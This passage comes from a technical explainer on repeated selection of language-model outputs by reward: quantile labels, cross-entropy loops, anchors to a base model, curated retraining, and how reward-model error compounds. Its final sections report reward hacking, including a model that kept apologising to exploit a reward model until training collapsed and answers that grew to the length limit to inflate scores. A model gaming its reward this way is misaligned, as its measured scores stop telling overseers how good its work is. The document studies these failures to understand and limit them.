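| 2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.90 | r_2 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.19 | r_2 |

After one round, r_3 already starts at the original cut-off for r_5, so all the texts in the top three bins would have counted as "best" in the first ranking. After three rounds, r_2 starts there too, and the bottom bin contains exactly the base-model texts that missed the first top bin. This agrees with the fall in toxicity that Lu and colleagues observed under all five labels.

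The model learned the embedding of the token r_5, the list of numbers that represents it internally, from texts scoring above 0.84. Sorting the pool again changes the training data but not the embedding. Until the next updates, a request for r_5 still produces the old top fifth, two thirds of which now fall below the new cut-off. Training then has to change what the token means, but maximum likelihood has no term that directly lowers the probability of the text scoring 1.0 after r_5. That probability falls only because other texts become more likely after r_5 and the probabilities must sum to one. Meanwhile, the same text now appears after r_3, whose earlier examples scored between −0.25 and 0.25.

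If training stops early, the label mixes its old and new meanings. For example, if the model gets halfway, half of its r_5 texts come from the old top bin and half from the new one, and a third of them miss the current cut-off. This lag is likely in practice. In the toxicity experiment, 500 updates on 128 texts each include about 12,800 texts with the top label. If the model answers each of the 85,000 training prompts once per round, the top bin grows from 17,000 texts at the start to 68,000 after three rounds, so the model trains on a shrinking share of the bin between sorts. The next section covers how imperfect fitting changes the outcome of repeated selection.

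Abadal Lloret and colleagues use words as labels, so when a text's label drifts from "nontoxic" to "very toxic" as the pool improves, the model also learns something false about what those words mean in English.

### Ties, ceilings and fixed shares

Many rewards are not continuous. A program that checks final answers gives 0 or 1, and a classifier may give its highest score to thousands of harmless texts. Suppose 70% of a pool scores 1 and the rest 0, with K = 5. The top three bins then contain only 1s, r_2 is half 1s and half 0s, and r_1 contains only 0s. Under exact fit, r_3, r_4 and r_5 all produce the same distribution, so the five labels give only three different distributions.

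Which of the tied texts get r_5 depends on the sorting routine. Cérou and Guyader attach a random number to each sample and use it to break ties, so the choice of label among tied samples is random. Many sorting routines instead keep tied items in their original order. This would put the newest or the oldest samples at the top of the tie, and the label would partly depend on a text's age.

The cut-off also stops moving when it reaches the maximum reward. Suppose 5% of the base model's samples get the highest possible score. If each round's samples replace the pool, 25% of the first round's new samples get that score, which is more than enough to fill the top bin. From then on the model writes only top-scoring texts under r_5, the tail share stays at 0.05, and the divergence from p_0 stays at ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A pool that keeps everything reaches this point one round later. Top scores then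 fill lower bins in that pool too, because every later batch consists entirely of top-scoring texts. After four rounds they make up 61% of the pool and fill three bins, and after nine rounds they fill four.

Some methods leave tied samples out of training instead of dividing them among labels. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to the same mathematics problem, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The training weight of an answer is its reward minus a chosen quantile of the group's rewards, divided by the group's standard deviation. The quantile is also either 0 or 1. At a quantile level of 0.4, it is 0 when the model solves the problem at most 60% of the time, so correct answers get a positive weight and wrong ones get zero. Above 60% it is 1, so wrong answers get a negative weight and correct ones get zero. With a tuned quantile level, about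 80% of all answers get a weight of zero. Quark would label all of those answers and use them in training.

Because a fifth of the pool is always "best" and a fifth always "worst", the labels can also come to mean nearly the same thing without any ties. In the replaced pool with normal rewards, the "worst" texts initially score below −0.84. After three rounds they score between 2.41 and 2.49, which fewer than one in a hundred base samples reach. The gap between the top of the worst bin and the bottom of the best has shrunk from 1.68 to 0.46. Asking for r_5 instead of r_1 now makes only a small difference in reward, and at some point the difference may be too small for a reader to notice. The labels don't show this change because ranking discards the size of the gaps.

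### Ranking across prompts or within them

The discussion so far assumed a single prompt. Quark ranks the replies to all its prompts together, so a reply's rank depends as much on how easy its prompt is as on how good the reply is. For example, an easy prompt and a hard prompt might have the same number of replies, with rewards averaging +1 on the easy prompt and −1 on the hard one, and a standard deviation of 1 on each. The top fifth of the combined pool then begins at a reward of about 1.28. On the easy prompt 39% of replies reach that level, and on the hard prompt about 1% do, so the easy prompt supplies 97% of the top bin.

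If the model fits the data exactly, this does less harm than it seems to. The loss function scores the reply given the prompt and the label, so the model does not learn to favour easy prompts. Given the hard prompt and r_5, it reproduces the best 1% of its replies to that prompt, which puts it 4.5 nats from p_0. On the easy prompt it reproduces the best 39%, at 0.9 nats, so the same label selects much more strictly on the hard prompt. If the pool were replaced, the imbalance would shrink, because all the new replies to either prompt would score above 1.28 and the easy prompt's share of the next top bin would fall to about 81%.

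An exact fit is least plausible where the examples are fewest. With a thousand replies to each prompt, the model would train on 389 top-labelled examples for the easy prompt and 11 for the hard one. With a larger difference between the means, the hard prompt would have none, as with the gardening question and the insult.

Real reward models show differences of this size between prompts. In the example, half of the variance in rewards lies between the prompts. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models for selection across prompts, first removed the part of the scores that could be predicted from features of the replies' text. Differences between prompts accounted for 26% to 55% of the remaining variance. If the share in the two-prompt example were 30% instead of half, about 88% of the top bin would still come from the easy prompt.

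Whether that is a fault depends on what the differences mean. If replies to one prompt are worse, ranking them lower is right, and a developer who wants to remove toxicity may want "nontoxic" to be equally strict for every prompt. The Perspective API has a common scale for this purpose, but reward models fitted to human comparisons do not. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows why: each prompt's scores can shift by a separate constant without changing any predicted preference.

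The constants might still be sensible, and *Poolwise* gives some idea of how often they are. On HelpSteer, a set of rated replies, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. On a set of Reddit posts, the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.24. Swapping one unrelated prompt for another in front of a fixed reply changed the reply's score about as much as changing the reply did. *InfAlign* (2024) compared scores with ranks for 100 replies to each of ten prompts. The relation varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score can mark an excellent reply to one prompt and an ordinary reply to another.

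People could also compare replies to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory never required both replies to answer the same prompt, and shows that, with normally distributed scores, pairs from different prompts differ more on average. In the two-prompt example, the average difference is 2.10 between prompts and 1.13 within one. Larger differences are easier to judge correctly. But most existing reward models were not trained on such comparisons.

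Ranking each prompt's replies separately removes the constants. In the example, the cut-offs become 1.84 for the easy prompt and −0.16 for the hard one, and a fifth of each prompt's replies are labelled "best". The label then means "good for this prompt". A reply to the hard prompt can be "best" with a score of −0.1, but the same score would be in the bottom fifth for the easy prompt.

Ranking each prompt's replies separately also requires many replies per prompt. With five replies and K = 5, the top bin contains only the best of the five, and that reply is worse than the base model's median once in 32 times. The share of base samples above an estimated cut-off varies by roughly √((K−1)/n) of its own size, where n is the number of samples ranked. For K = 5, that is 40% with 25 samples and under 1% with 85,000. Ousherovitch and Tewari's large buffer worked when all the protein sequences answered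 the same request. In their second task, the target depended on an input sequence, so a reward of 5 could be excellent for one input and poor for another. They concluded that a buffer across inputs would give invalid quantiles, so they ranked each sequence among 25 generated for the same input and accepted the noisier ranks. Ranking within a training batch avoids the cross-prompt problem only if the whole batch shares a prompt. A batch of mixed prompts has that problem and few samples as well.

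Reinforcement learning for mathematics offers some evidence on how much the choice matters, although it uses numerical weights instead of labels. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a prompt's group of answers and divides by a standard deviation, which can come from the same group or from the whole batch. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the group's own standard deviation, scoring 87.1% rather than 85.3% on the harder part of a set of school mathematics problems and 97.2% rather than 96.1% on the easier part. *Part I* (2025), which tests common techniques for training reasoning models, found that the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between scaling by group, scaling by batch and not scaling at all. These results conflict, and they mostly concern the spread of the rewards.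 At least the first two papers subtract each prompt's own average in every version, so they don't test the step that removes the difference between +1 and −1.

Comparing within a prompt doesn't make all prompts count equally, either. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO gives them all zero weight, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports that this happened to a large fraction of groups of eight early in training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the size of the updates from problems of different difficulty and found that the easy ones dominated. Training only on hard problems didn't solve this, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama model then learned much more slowly. Per-prompt bins would give hard problems their full share of top labels, but some of those labels would go to wrong answers.

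Under both ways of ranking, the cut-off moves as the model improves. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also compares replies within a prompt, but it ranks each reply against samples from a frozen reference model, so the cut-off stays fixed.

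## What repeated selection optimises and how training is anchored

The calculations so far assumed that the model reproduces every bin perfectly. A real model trains on limited samples for a limited number of updates, and it smooths over its training data. Repeated selection still tends to raise the measured reward, but the model can stop improving well short of the best replies and can lose good kinds of reply. Developers therefore add anchors, which tie the model to the base model or to earlier samples.

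### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a search procedure first used to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Each round draws samples from the current distribution, keeps the best fraction, and refits the distribution to the kept samples by maximum likelihood, without labels. A version of Quark that trained only on the top bin and emptied its pool every round, as AlpacaFarm's does, would be a cross-entropy method that keeps 1/K of its samples.

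The refitting step can make the loop stall. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) analyses a case in which every fitted distribution is normal and the reward is linear. Suppose each sample is a number, its reward is that number, and the base distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best fifth of the samples have a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The next normal distribution is given this mean and standard deviation, and its best fifth is narrower again by the same factor. Each round therefore moves the mean less than half as far as the round before. The cut-off for the best fifth rises from 0.84 to 1.79, 2.24 and 2.45, but it never passes 2.63, a level that about one base sample in 230 reaches. With an exact fit, the cut-off would have passed 2.63 in the third round of new samples and kept rising.

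The loop doesn't stall if each refit also gives enough weight to the current distribution. In this example, the spread grows each round as long as the kept samples get less than 60% of the weight in the likelihood. Averaging the old and new means and variances directly, a common way to smooth the method, doesn't prevent the stall, because the variance shrinks at any step size.

A language model can represent far more kinds of distribution than a normal curve can, so these numbers don't apply to text. But the Quark run that trained only on the top bin most resembled a cross-entropy method, and it also lost the most variety.

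### An objective that changes with the model

Information-geometric optimisation is a general account of such loops. It gives each sample a weight that depends on its rank under the current distribution, for example 1 for the top fifth and 0 for the rest. It then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average weight most for a given small KL divergence from the current distribution. Like Quark, it uses only the order of the rewards.

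Each step ranks samples against the distribution it started from, and that ranking stays fixed during the step. If the ranking changed with the parameters, the objective would be constant, because a fifth of any distribution's samples are in its own top fifth and the average weight would always be 0.2. Right after a move, as Ollivier and colleagues put it, "previously good points do not seem so good any more", so each round optimises a new function. In principle, the loop could go in circles, because distribution B could score better than A under A's ranking while A scores better than B under B's.

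Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, proved that this can't happen when the weights are all-or-nothing, as in the example. Suppose each round picks the parameters that maximise

(1 − δ) · (average of log p_θ(y) over the current model's samples) + δ · (average of log p_θ(y) over the top 1/K of them),

where δ is a step size above 0 and at most 1. Then the cut-off for the model's best 1/K never falls. It rises strictly unless the model has stopped changing or the new model has a positive chance of scoring exactly at the old cut-off. The result holds for any reward function, but it assumes infinitely many samples and an update that finds the single best parameters.

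The main step of the proof also applies to less perfect training. Let g be the average increase in log-probability over all the texts the old model could have written above the cut-off, including those outside the training sample. Averaged over the same texts, the ratio of new to old probability equals K times the new model's chance of reaching the old cut-off. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so that chance is at least e^g/K. With K = 5, an average increase of 0.5 nats per text guarantees that at least about 33% of new samples reach the old cut-off, up from 20%. A model that merely memorises its training texts makes them much more probable without achieving this increase across all the top texts.

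The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- With finitely many samples, Akimoto and Ollivier show only that improvement becomes near certain as the sample grows, and only for a class of simple distributions that includes normal curves. They give no sample size that would be enough.
- The average reward can fall while the cut-off rises, because the theorem does not restrict the other four fifths of the samples.
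- The cut-off can rise in every round and still stall, as it does on the way to 2.63.

Quark also falls outside the theorem because it keeps old samples. The same inequality then compares the new model with the whole pool. A model can beat a pool full of base-model text and still be worse than the previous round's model.

### How variety disappears

Selection narrows a distribution even when the trained model fits the selected replies perfectly. If the base model were uniform over a finite set of replies, the trained model's KL divergence from it would equal the loss in entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Selection is meant to cause this loss, since the replies it removes scored lower.

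Finite samples cause a further loss of variety that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose 5% of the replies above the cut-off are dialogues, the rest are plain prose, and both kinds score equally well. If the training sample contains 20 top replies, there is a 36% chance that none of them is a dialogue, and a model that fits such a sample exactly will never write a dialogue again. Even when the rarer kind survives, its share drifts randomly from round to round. If each round trains on n top replies, the chance that two random replies are of different kinds shrinks by a fraction 1/n per round on average, so with n = 50 it halves in about 34 rounds. The measured reward stays the same, so a developer who tracks only the reward won't notice.

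Information-geometric optimisation that starts close to a uniform distribution loses as little variety as possible for the progress made at each small step. Ollivier and colleagues point out that this property is greedy, so it doesn't guarantee the most varied distribution at the end of a run.

### Retraining on curated outputs

Something similar happens when people choose which of a model's outputs enter later training data. Image generators such as Midjourney show four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and at least one public dataset consists of such picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model produces m candidates, a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is the reward, and the next model trains only on the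 picks.

A single round can multiply an output's probability by at most m. As m grows, the multiplier approaches e^r(x) divided by its average, so after t rounds the model's distribution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)). This distribution also solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, maximising expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from p_0, with β = 1/t. The loop therefore acts like reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every round, although nobody sets a penalty or computes a reward. If one output's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds.

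Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, and that this variance goes to zero. If the base model has a positive chance of producing outputs with the maximum reward, the loop converges to p_0 restricted to those outputs. Quark's cut-off gives the same distribution once it reaches the maximum reward.

Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, show the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the simulated users liked airplanes best, and the retrained model produced more and more of them. Ferbach and colleagues curated samples by a classifier's confidence and found that retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

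Mixing reference data into each round of training keeps outputs from disappearing altogether. If each round uses one part reference data to λ parts curated samples, the model gives every output at least 1/(1+λ) of its reference probability. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r still ends up above its reference level. The increase they guarantee is proportional to λ/(1+λ)³, which is largest at λ = 1/2. It goes to zero as λ grows, even though training on curated samples alone drives the reward to its maximum, so the bound is a poor guide to how much the reference data lowers the reward.

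A small share of original data protects only weakly against bad selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, some of the simulated users picked maliciously. Adding real pictures pulled the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of them did not undo the damage.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, the model can collapse onto any single item that starts with a large enough advantage, and users come to prefer that item. With enough reference data, there is one stable outcome regardless of the starting point. Judging by the constants in their key lemma, the proof requires reference data to make up more than five sixths of the training mix even when users barely discriminate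 between items, and more than 99% when they discriminate moderately. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less may be enough in practice.

### What Quark's penalty holds in place

Quark also mixes in the base model, through its KL penalty. Take one position in a reply, and let b(v) be the share of the bin's texts with the same prompt and the same tokens so far that continue with token v. At this position, training maximises

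sum over v of b(v) · log p(v) − β · sum over v of p_0(v) · log( p_0(v) / p(v) ).

The part of the penalty that contains only p_0 is a constant. What remains is the sum of (b(v) + β · p_0(v)) · log p(v), which is maximum likelihood on a blend of two data sources. The optimum is therefore

p(v) = ( b(v) + β · p_0(v) ) / (1 + β).

With β = 0.05, the trained model ideally draws each token from the bin's distribution 95.2% of the time and from the base model's distribution 4.8% of the time.

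This limits what the model can forget, since no token falls below 1/21 of its base probability, and KL(p_0‖p_θ) therefore can't exceed ln 21, or 3.04 nats, at any position. The penalty hardly limits what the model can take up, because there is no similar limit on KL(p_θ‖p_0), which measures how far the model has moved into text the base model would rarely write. For example, if every text in the bin continues with a token that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, that token has a 95% probability at the optimum.

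Even the floor is weak for whole replies, because the factor of 1/21 applies again at every token. Ferbach and colleagues mix whole outputs, so with λ = 20 about 4.8% of the training data is reference data and the rest is curated. Quark's optimum instead mixes at each token, so a 20-token reply has only a 38% chance of containing no token from the base component, and a 500-token reply contains about 24 on average. Most of these tokens are harmless, since the base model mostly writes ordinary text, but any of them can make the rest of a good reply worse.

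The penalty doesn't determine where the loop ends up either, because the bin's distribution b changes every round and the optimum changes with it. If the pool is replaced each round, a reply of T tokens in the top bin gets at least K/(1+β)^T times its previous probability. For K = 5 and β = 0.05, this factor is above one for replies of up to 32 tokens. Probabilities can't grow forever, so for such short replies the cut-off has to keep rising until it reaches a ceiling. For longer replies the bound doesn't guarantee growth, and the leaked base tokens might balance the selection.

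With the two distributions in the sample code's order, the floor nearly vanishes. A token that never appears in the bin keeps a fraction e^(D − 1/β) of its base probability, where D is the trained model's divergence from p_0 at that position. For β = 0.05 and D = 3, the fraction is one in 24 million, compared with one in 21 with the other order. If the toxicity experiment used the sample code's order, it is less surprising that removing the penalty changed so little.

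### Weighting samples back towards the base model

A different anchor comes from protein design, where the reward model is a trained predictor of some property, such as how brightly a protein glows, and is often reliable only near its training data. Brookes and Listgarten first built DbAS, a method that assumes the predictor is accurate (*Design by adaptive sampling*, 2018). The predictor gives the probability P(S|x) that sequence x meets the goal S. In each round, DbAS draws sequences from the current generative model, weights each by P(S_t|x) and refits the model to the weighted sequences. S_t is an easier version of the goal that DbAS makes harder as the samples improve. If the predictor's output includes no uncertainty, the weights are all 0 or 1, and DbAS is essentially the cross-entropy method.

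Conditioning by adaptive sampling, or CbAS, adds one factor to the weight. In Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, the weight is

( p_0(x) / p_t(x) ) · P(S_t|x),

where p_t is the current model and p_0 is a model of the predictor's training data. The ratio cancels the effect of having sampled from p_t. Whatever the earlier rounds did, the target in each round is p_0 conditioned on S_t.

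When the cut-off is sharp and the fit exact, the extra factor makes no difference, because repeated conditioning already gives p_0 restricted to designs above the latest cut-off. The factor matters when the label is noisy. Suppose two designs are equally common under p_0 and meet the goal with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Conditioning once gives them shares of 60% and 40%, and CbAS keeps those shares in later rounds. DbAS weights the designs by the same probabilities again in every round, so after ten rounds the shares are 98% and 2%.

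The factor also corrects fitting errors. In the normal-curve example, the cross-entropy method's second refit has a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. With CbAS weights, it has a mean of 2.19 and a standard deviation of 0.36, and the loop doesn't stall if samples are unlimited.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on green fluorescent protein. They fitted one model to measurements of 34,256 bright variants and treated its output as the true brightness. They trained three predictors, a single neural network and ensembles of 5 and 20, on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so that the search had to leave the region where the predictors were reliable. All three were badly biased on brighter proteins. CbAS and seven other methods each ran three times with each predictor, with a limit of 10,000 sequences per run. CbAS found the proteins with the highest "true" brightness. DbAS and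 the other two methods without a p_0 anchor found sequences that the predictor rated highly but whose "true" brightness was low. The results appear as charts, and three runs per setting are few, but the failure followed the same pattern with all three predictors.

A later experiment is less favourable to the anchor. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) searched for superconductors with a high critical temperature, the temperature below which a material superconducts. They again used a fitted model as the truth. The table gives averages over ten trials for the samples that the predictor rated highest. It omits the versions that retrain the predictor, which the next section discusses. The "feedback" method keeps old samples in its training set and replaces them gradually.

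| Method | Anchor | Median true temperature (K) | Highest true temperature (K) | Predictor's error (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CbAS | Weights towards p_0 | 51.5 | 103.8 | 17.2 |
| Feedback | Old samples | 49.2 | 100.6 | 17.5 |
| DbAS | None | 57.0 | 98.4 | 29.6 |

CbAS kept the search where the predictor's scores were more accurate, but its typical material was slightly worse than DbAS's, and only its best material was better. Fannjiang and Listgarten don't report whether the differences between methods exceed chance. An anchor can make the search worse when the predictor is exactly right. In Brookes and Listgarten's tests on short DNA sequences with error-free predictors, DbAS nearly always found the best of up to 67 million sequences, while the methods that stayed close to their initial data did little better than random search.

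The weights can also make the refit unreliable, because a few samples that p_0 favours far more than p_t does can dominate it. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If 990 samples have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective size is only 39. In the normal-curve example, the variance of the weights is infinite once the fitted curve has narrowed to 0.47, so a real run would not reliably get the refit described above. Brookes and colleagues argue that the weighting itself keeps the model close enough to p_0 to avoid this problem, but that depends on the fitted model having tails as wide as the target's.

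The ratio is easy to compute for language models, since both probabilities are products over tokens, but it varies widely for long texts. If the log-ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of only 0.1, then 1,000 samples of 500 tokens each have an effective sample size of about seven. One remedy, which Fannjiang and Listgarten use for similar weights, is to raise each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. If this were done to the ratio in CbAS, α = 0 would give DbAS and α = 1 would give the full correction. A value in between would make the weights more stable than the full correction does, but would weaken the anchor.

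Even the full correction doesn't limit how far the model moves. It keeps p_0 as the distribution being conditioned, but the developer can still choose an arbitrarily rare goal. Conditioning p_0 on a one-in-a-million event puts the model 13.8 nats away from p_0.

### A cut-off that never falls

DbAS and CbAS set the easier goal S_t from a percentile of the latest samples, much as Quark sets its cut-off. For DbAS, Brookes and Listgarten also keep the previous cut-off if the new percentile is lower. Brookes and colleagues describe the same rule for CbAS but don't include it in their pseudo-code.

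The rule that the cut-off can never fall has no effect under exact fit, because the cut-off rises anyway. It matters when a round goes badly. In the variant of the twenty-reply example where the new replies all scored below 12, the rule would have kept the cut-off at 66, so the replies scoring 52 and 57 would not have become "best".

But the top bin no longer has a guaranteed size, just as with a fixed threshold, and only two of those twenty replies would have had the top label. The rule also turns sampling noise into an upward bias, because a batch with unusually high rewards by chance can raise the cut-off permanently. Suppose the model has stopped changing and the cut-off for the top fifth is estimated from 100 samples each round. After 20 rounds, the cut-off is the highest of the 20 estimates, and only about one new sample in eight reaches it.

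### Keeping old samples

Quark's pool also anchors training. Base-model texts that stay in the ranking slow the rise of the cut-off, as the tail-share calculation showed. They also protect variety to some extent. If the current model has stopped writing dialogues, old ones in the pool can still train it as long as they score above the cut-off. They can keep doing so permanently when many replies share the maximum reward. If the cut-off keeps rising, however, the old dialogues eventually drop into lower bins, and the model learns to write them only under lower labels.

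Old texts may help keep the model's writing fluent even when they are in the lower bins, as the toxicity experiment suggested, but they aren't samples from the current model. Ollivier and colleagues allow a loop to reuse them if it weights each by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. CbAS instead weights samples towards p_0. Quark uses neither correction, so its top bin is the highest-reward part of a mixture of all the models so far, in proportion to the number of samples each contributed.

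Brookes and Listgarten suspect that retaining old samples held the feedback method back in their DNA tests. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the feedback method also used a fixed threshold while DbAS kept raising its own. In the superconductor experiment, the feedback method had almost the same predictor error as CbAS without using probability ratios. Retention takes less computation and is steadier than weighting, but how strongly it anchors training depends on how many old samples remain and how fast new ones arrive. The anchor weakens as the pool fills with later models' text. Some robot-learning systems restart each round from a pretrained checkpoint, which avoids this dilution for the parameters but doesn't change the data.

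## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Measured reward is true quality plus error, and every round selects for both. Without the error, a higher cut-off would mean better text, and anchors would matter much less. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can learn to reproduce the error.

Reward model errors include fresh noise, which changes each time the model scores a text, and persistent error, which stays the same. For example, an AI judge that samples its verdicts may give a reply 7 out of 10 on one reading and 5 on the next, while a reward model that overrates long replies overrates the same long reply every time. Because persistent error is a function of the text, a model can learn to write texts that have it.

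### Noise that changes with every scoring

Suppose the true quality of the base model's replies is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each scoring adds fresh, independent noise with the same distribution. Measured reward then has variance 2. With K = 5, the top bin's average measured reward is 1.98, but its average true quality is only 0.99. The rest is noise, so if the same texts were scored again, their average would fall to about 0.99.

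The model can't learn this luck, because two replies of equal quality have the same chance of earning the top label. If the fit is exact, the label doesn't change their relative probabilities. But noise still weakens the selection, and it does so more in the next round. In the top bin, the variance of true quality has shrunk to about 0.61, while the noise in the next round's scores still has variance 1. Quality therefore accounts for 0.61/1.61, or about 38%, of the variance in those scores, down from 50%. If the new distribution of quality is also roughly normal, the next selection raises mean quality by only 0.67.

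Averaging four independent scores for each reply cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the first gain from 0.99 to 1.25.

The same reasoning applies to a checker that marks answers right or wrong. If it reverses its verdict at random 40% of the time, it accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Each round of exact conditioning on acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. If the pool is replaced each round, a model that starts at 20% correct reaches about 94% after ten rounds.

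Reinforcement learning experiments show similar tolerance, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of training with automatically checked answers. In one, randomly reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.85% to 72.02%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Results with artificial noise are also weak evidence about persistent error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trains models to write code, redraws the noise each time a prompt comes up and warns that these experiments don't cover a checker's lasting blind spots.

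### Errors the model can learn

Now suppose the error has the same distribution as before but is persistent. The first selection gives the same averages, 1.98 and 0.99, but the texts would still average 1.98 on a second scoring, and so would new samples from the trained model. Half of the measured gain is error that the model has learned to reproduce.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, each extra point of measured reward brings, on average,

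variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

points of true quality. With equal variances this is one half, however high the cut-off goes. The table compares the two kinds of error under exact fit, with K = 5 and a pool that the developer replaces each round. The column for fresh noise treats quality as normal throughout.

| Selections so far | True quality, fresh noise | Measured reward, persistent error | True quality, persistent error |
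| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 3.05 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 3.87 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A poor text is unlikely to score too high four times if the reward model's noise is drawn independently each round, but if the error persists, a text that scored too high once will do so again.

Selection also makes the score less informative about quality. Measured reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.71 among the base model's samples, but only 0.42 within the first top bin, because texts that the reward model overrates can get in with lower quality. A reward model that agreed well with people on ordinary samples may therefore rank later samples poorly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a misleading feature correlates with quality in the preference data but not in the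 trained model's text.

Persistent reward model errors can be crude. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the measured reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers changed most in length, growing by 87 words on average until they clustered at the generation limit.

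In Gao and colleagues' formula, quality rises more slowly than measured reward but never falls. It can fall under other patterns of error, such as errors concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks texts correctly but reverses the order of the best tenth. The first top fifth contains the same texts as under a perfect ranking, so their average quality is at the 90th percentile. After a second selection, the average is at the 92nd percentile instead of the 98th, and after a third, it is at 90.4 instead of 99.6. Because quality still rises in the second round, the problem would not show in the early rounds. Errors confined to the lower four fifths would not affect the top label under exact fit.

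Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach the same conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They calculate that as optimisation increases, a reward model soon gives close to the ideal result even if it ranks only the best 10% of replies correctly. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of grading criteria for each prompt, and they refined the lists by comparing pairs of excellent replies. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the refined criteria beat a stronger reference model on 39.7% of one set of general prompts, compared with 31.3% when trained on the original criteria. GPT-4.1 also judged the replies, so these results show improvement only by its standard.

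### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can wipe out the gain in true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One of their theorems concerns conditioning on measured reward above a cut-off, which is what the top label does under exact fit. It has three conditions:

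- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For very high levels, the sum of two independent errors exceeds the level about twice as often as one error does.
- The tail of quality is much thinner than the tail of error. For some p above 1, t^p times the chance that quality exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that error exceeds t.

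As the cut-off t then rises without limit, the average quality of the texts above it returns to the base model's average.

In the proof, a text can reach a very high cut-off t through exceptional quality, an exceptional error, or moderately high quality combined with a moderately large error. Exceptional quality is far rarer than an exceptional error, and when the error is subexponential, one huge error is also more likely than the moderate combination. Almost all the texts above the cut-off therefore combine ordinary quality with a huge error. Higher quality barely improves a text's chance of reaching such a high cut-off, because the tail of the error is so flat. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A text of quality 2 is then nearly twice as likely as a text of quality 0 to reach a cut-off of 10, but only 6% more likely to reach a cut-off of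 100.

With this error and standard normal quality, the average quality first rises and then falls:

| Cut-off in measured reward | Tail share | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.004% | 0.10 |

Kwa and colleagues also prove, more reassuringly, that average quality grows without limit as the cut-off rises if the error's tail is light enough, quality has no upper limit, and error and quality are independent. Without independence, this can fail. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 for texts with quality between −1 and 1 but is zero for all others. The texts that reach a high cut-off are then mostly those in the middle range with large errors, so average quality approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a text of quality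 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the cut-off than other texts in that range.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 16,000 generated texts scores that looked approximately normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. These tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them, and the researchers think the errors probably depend on quality.

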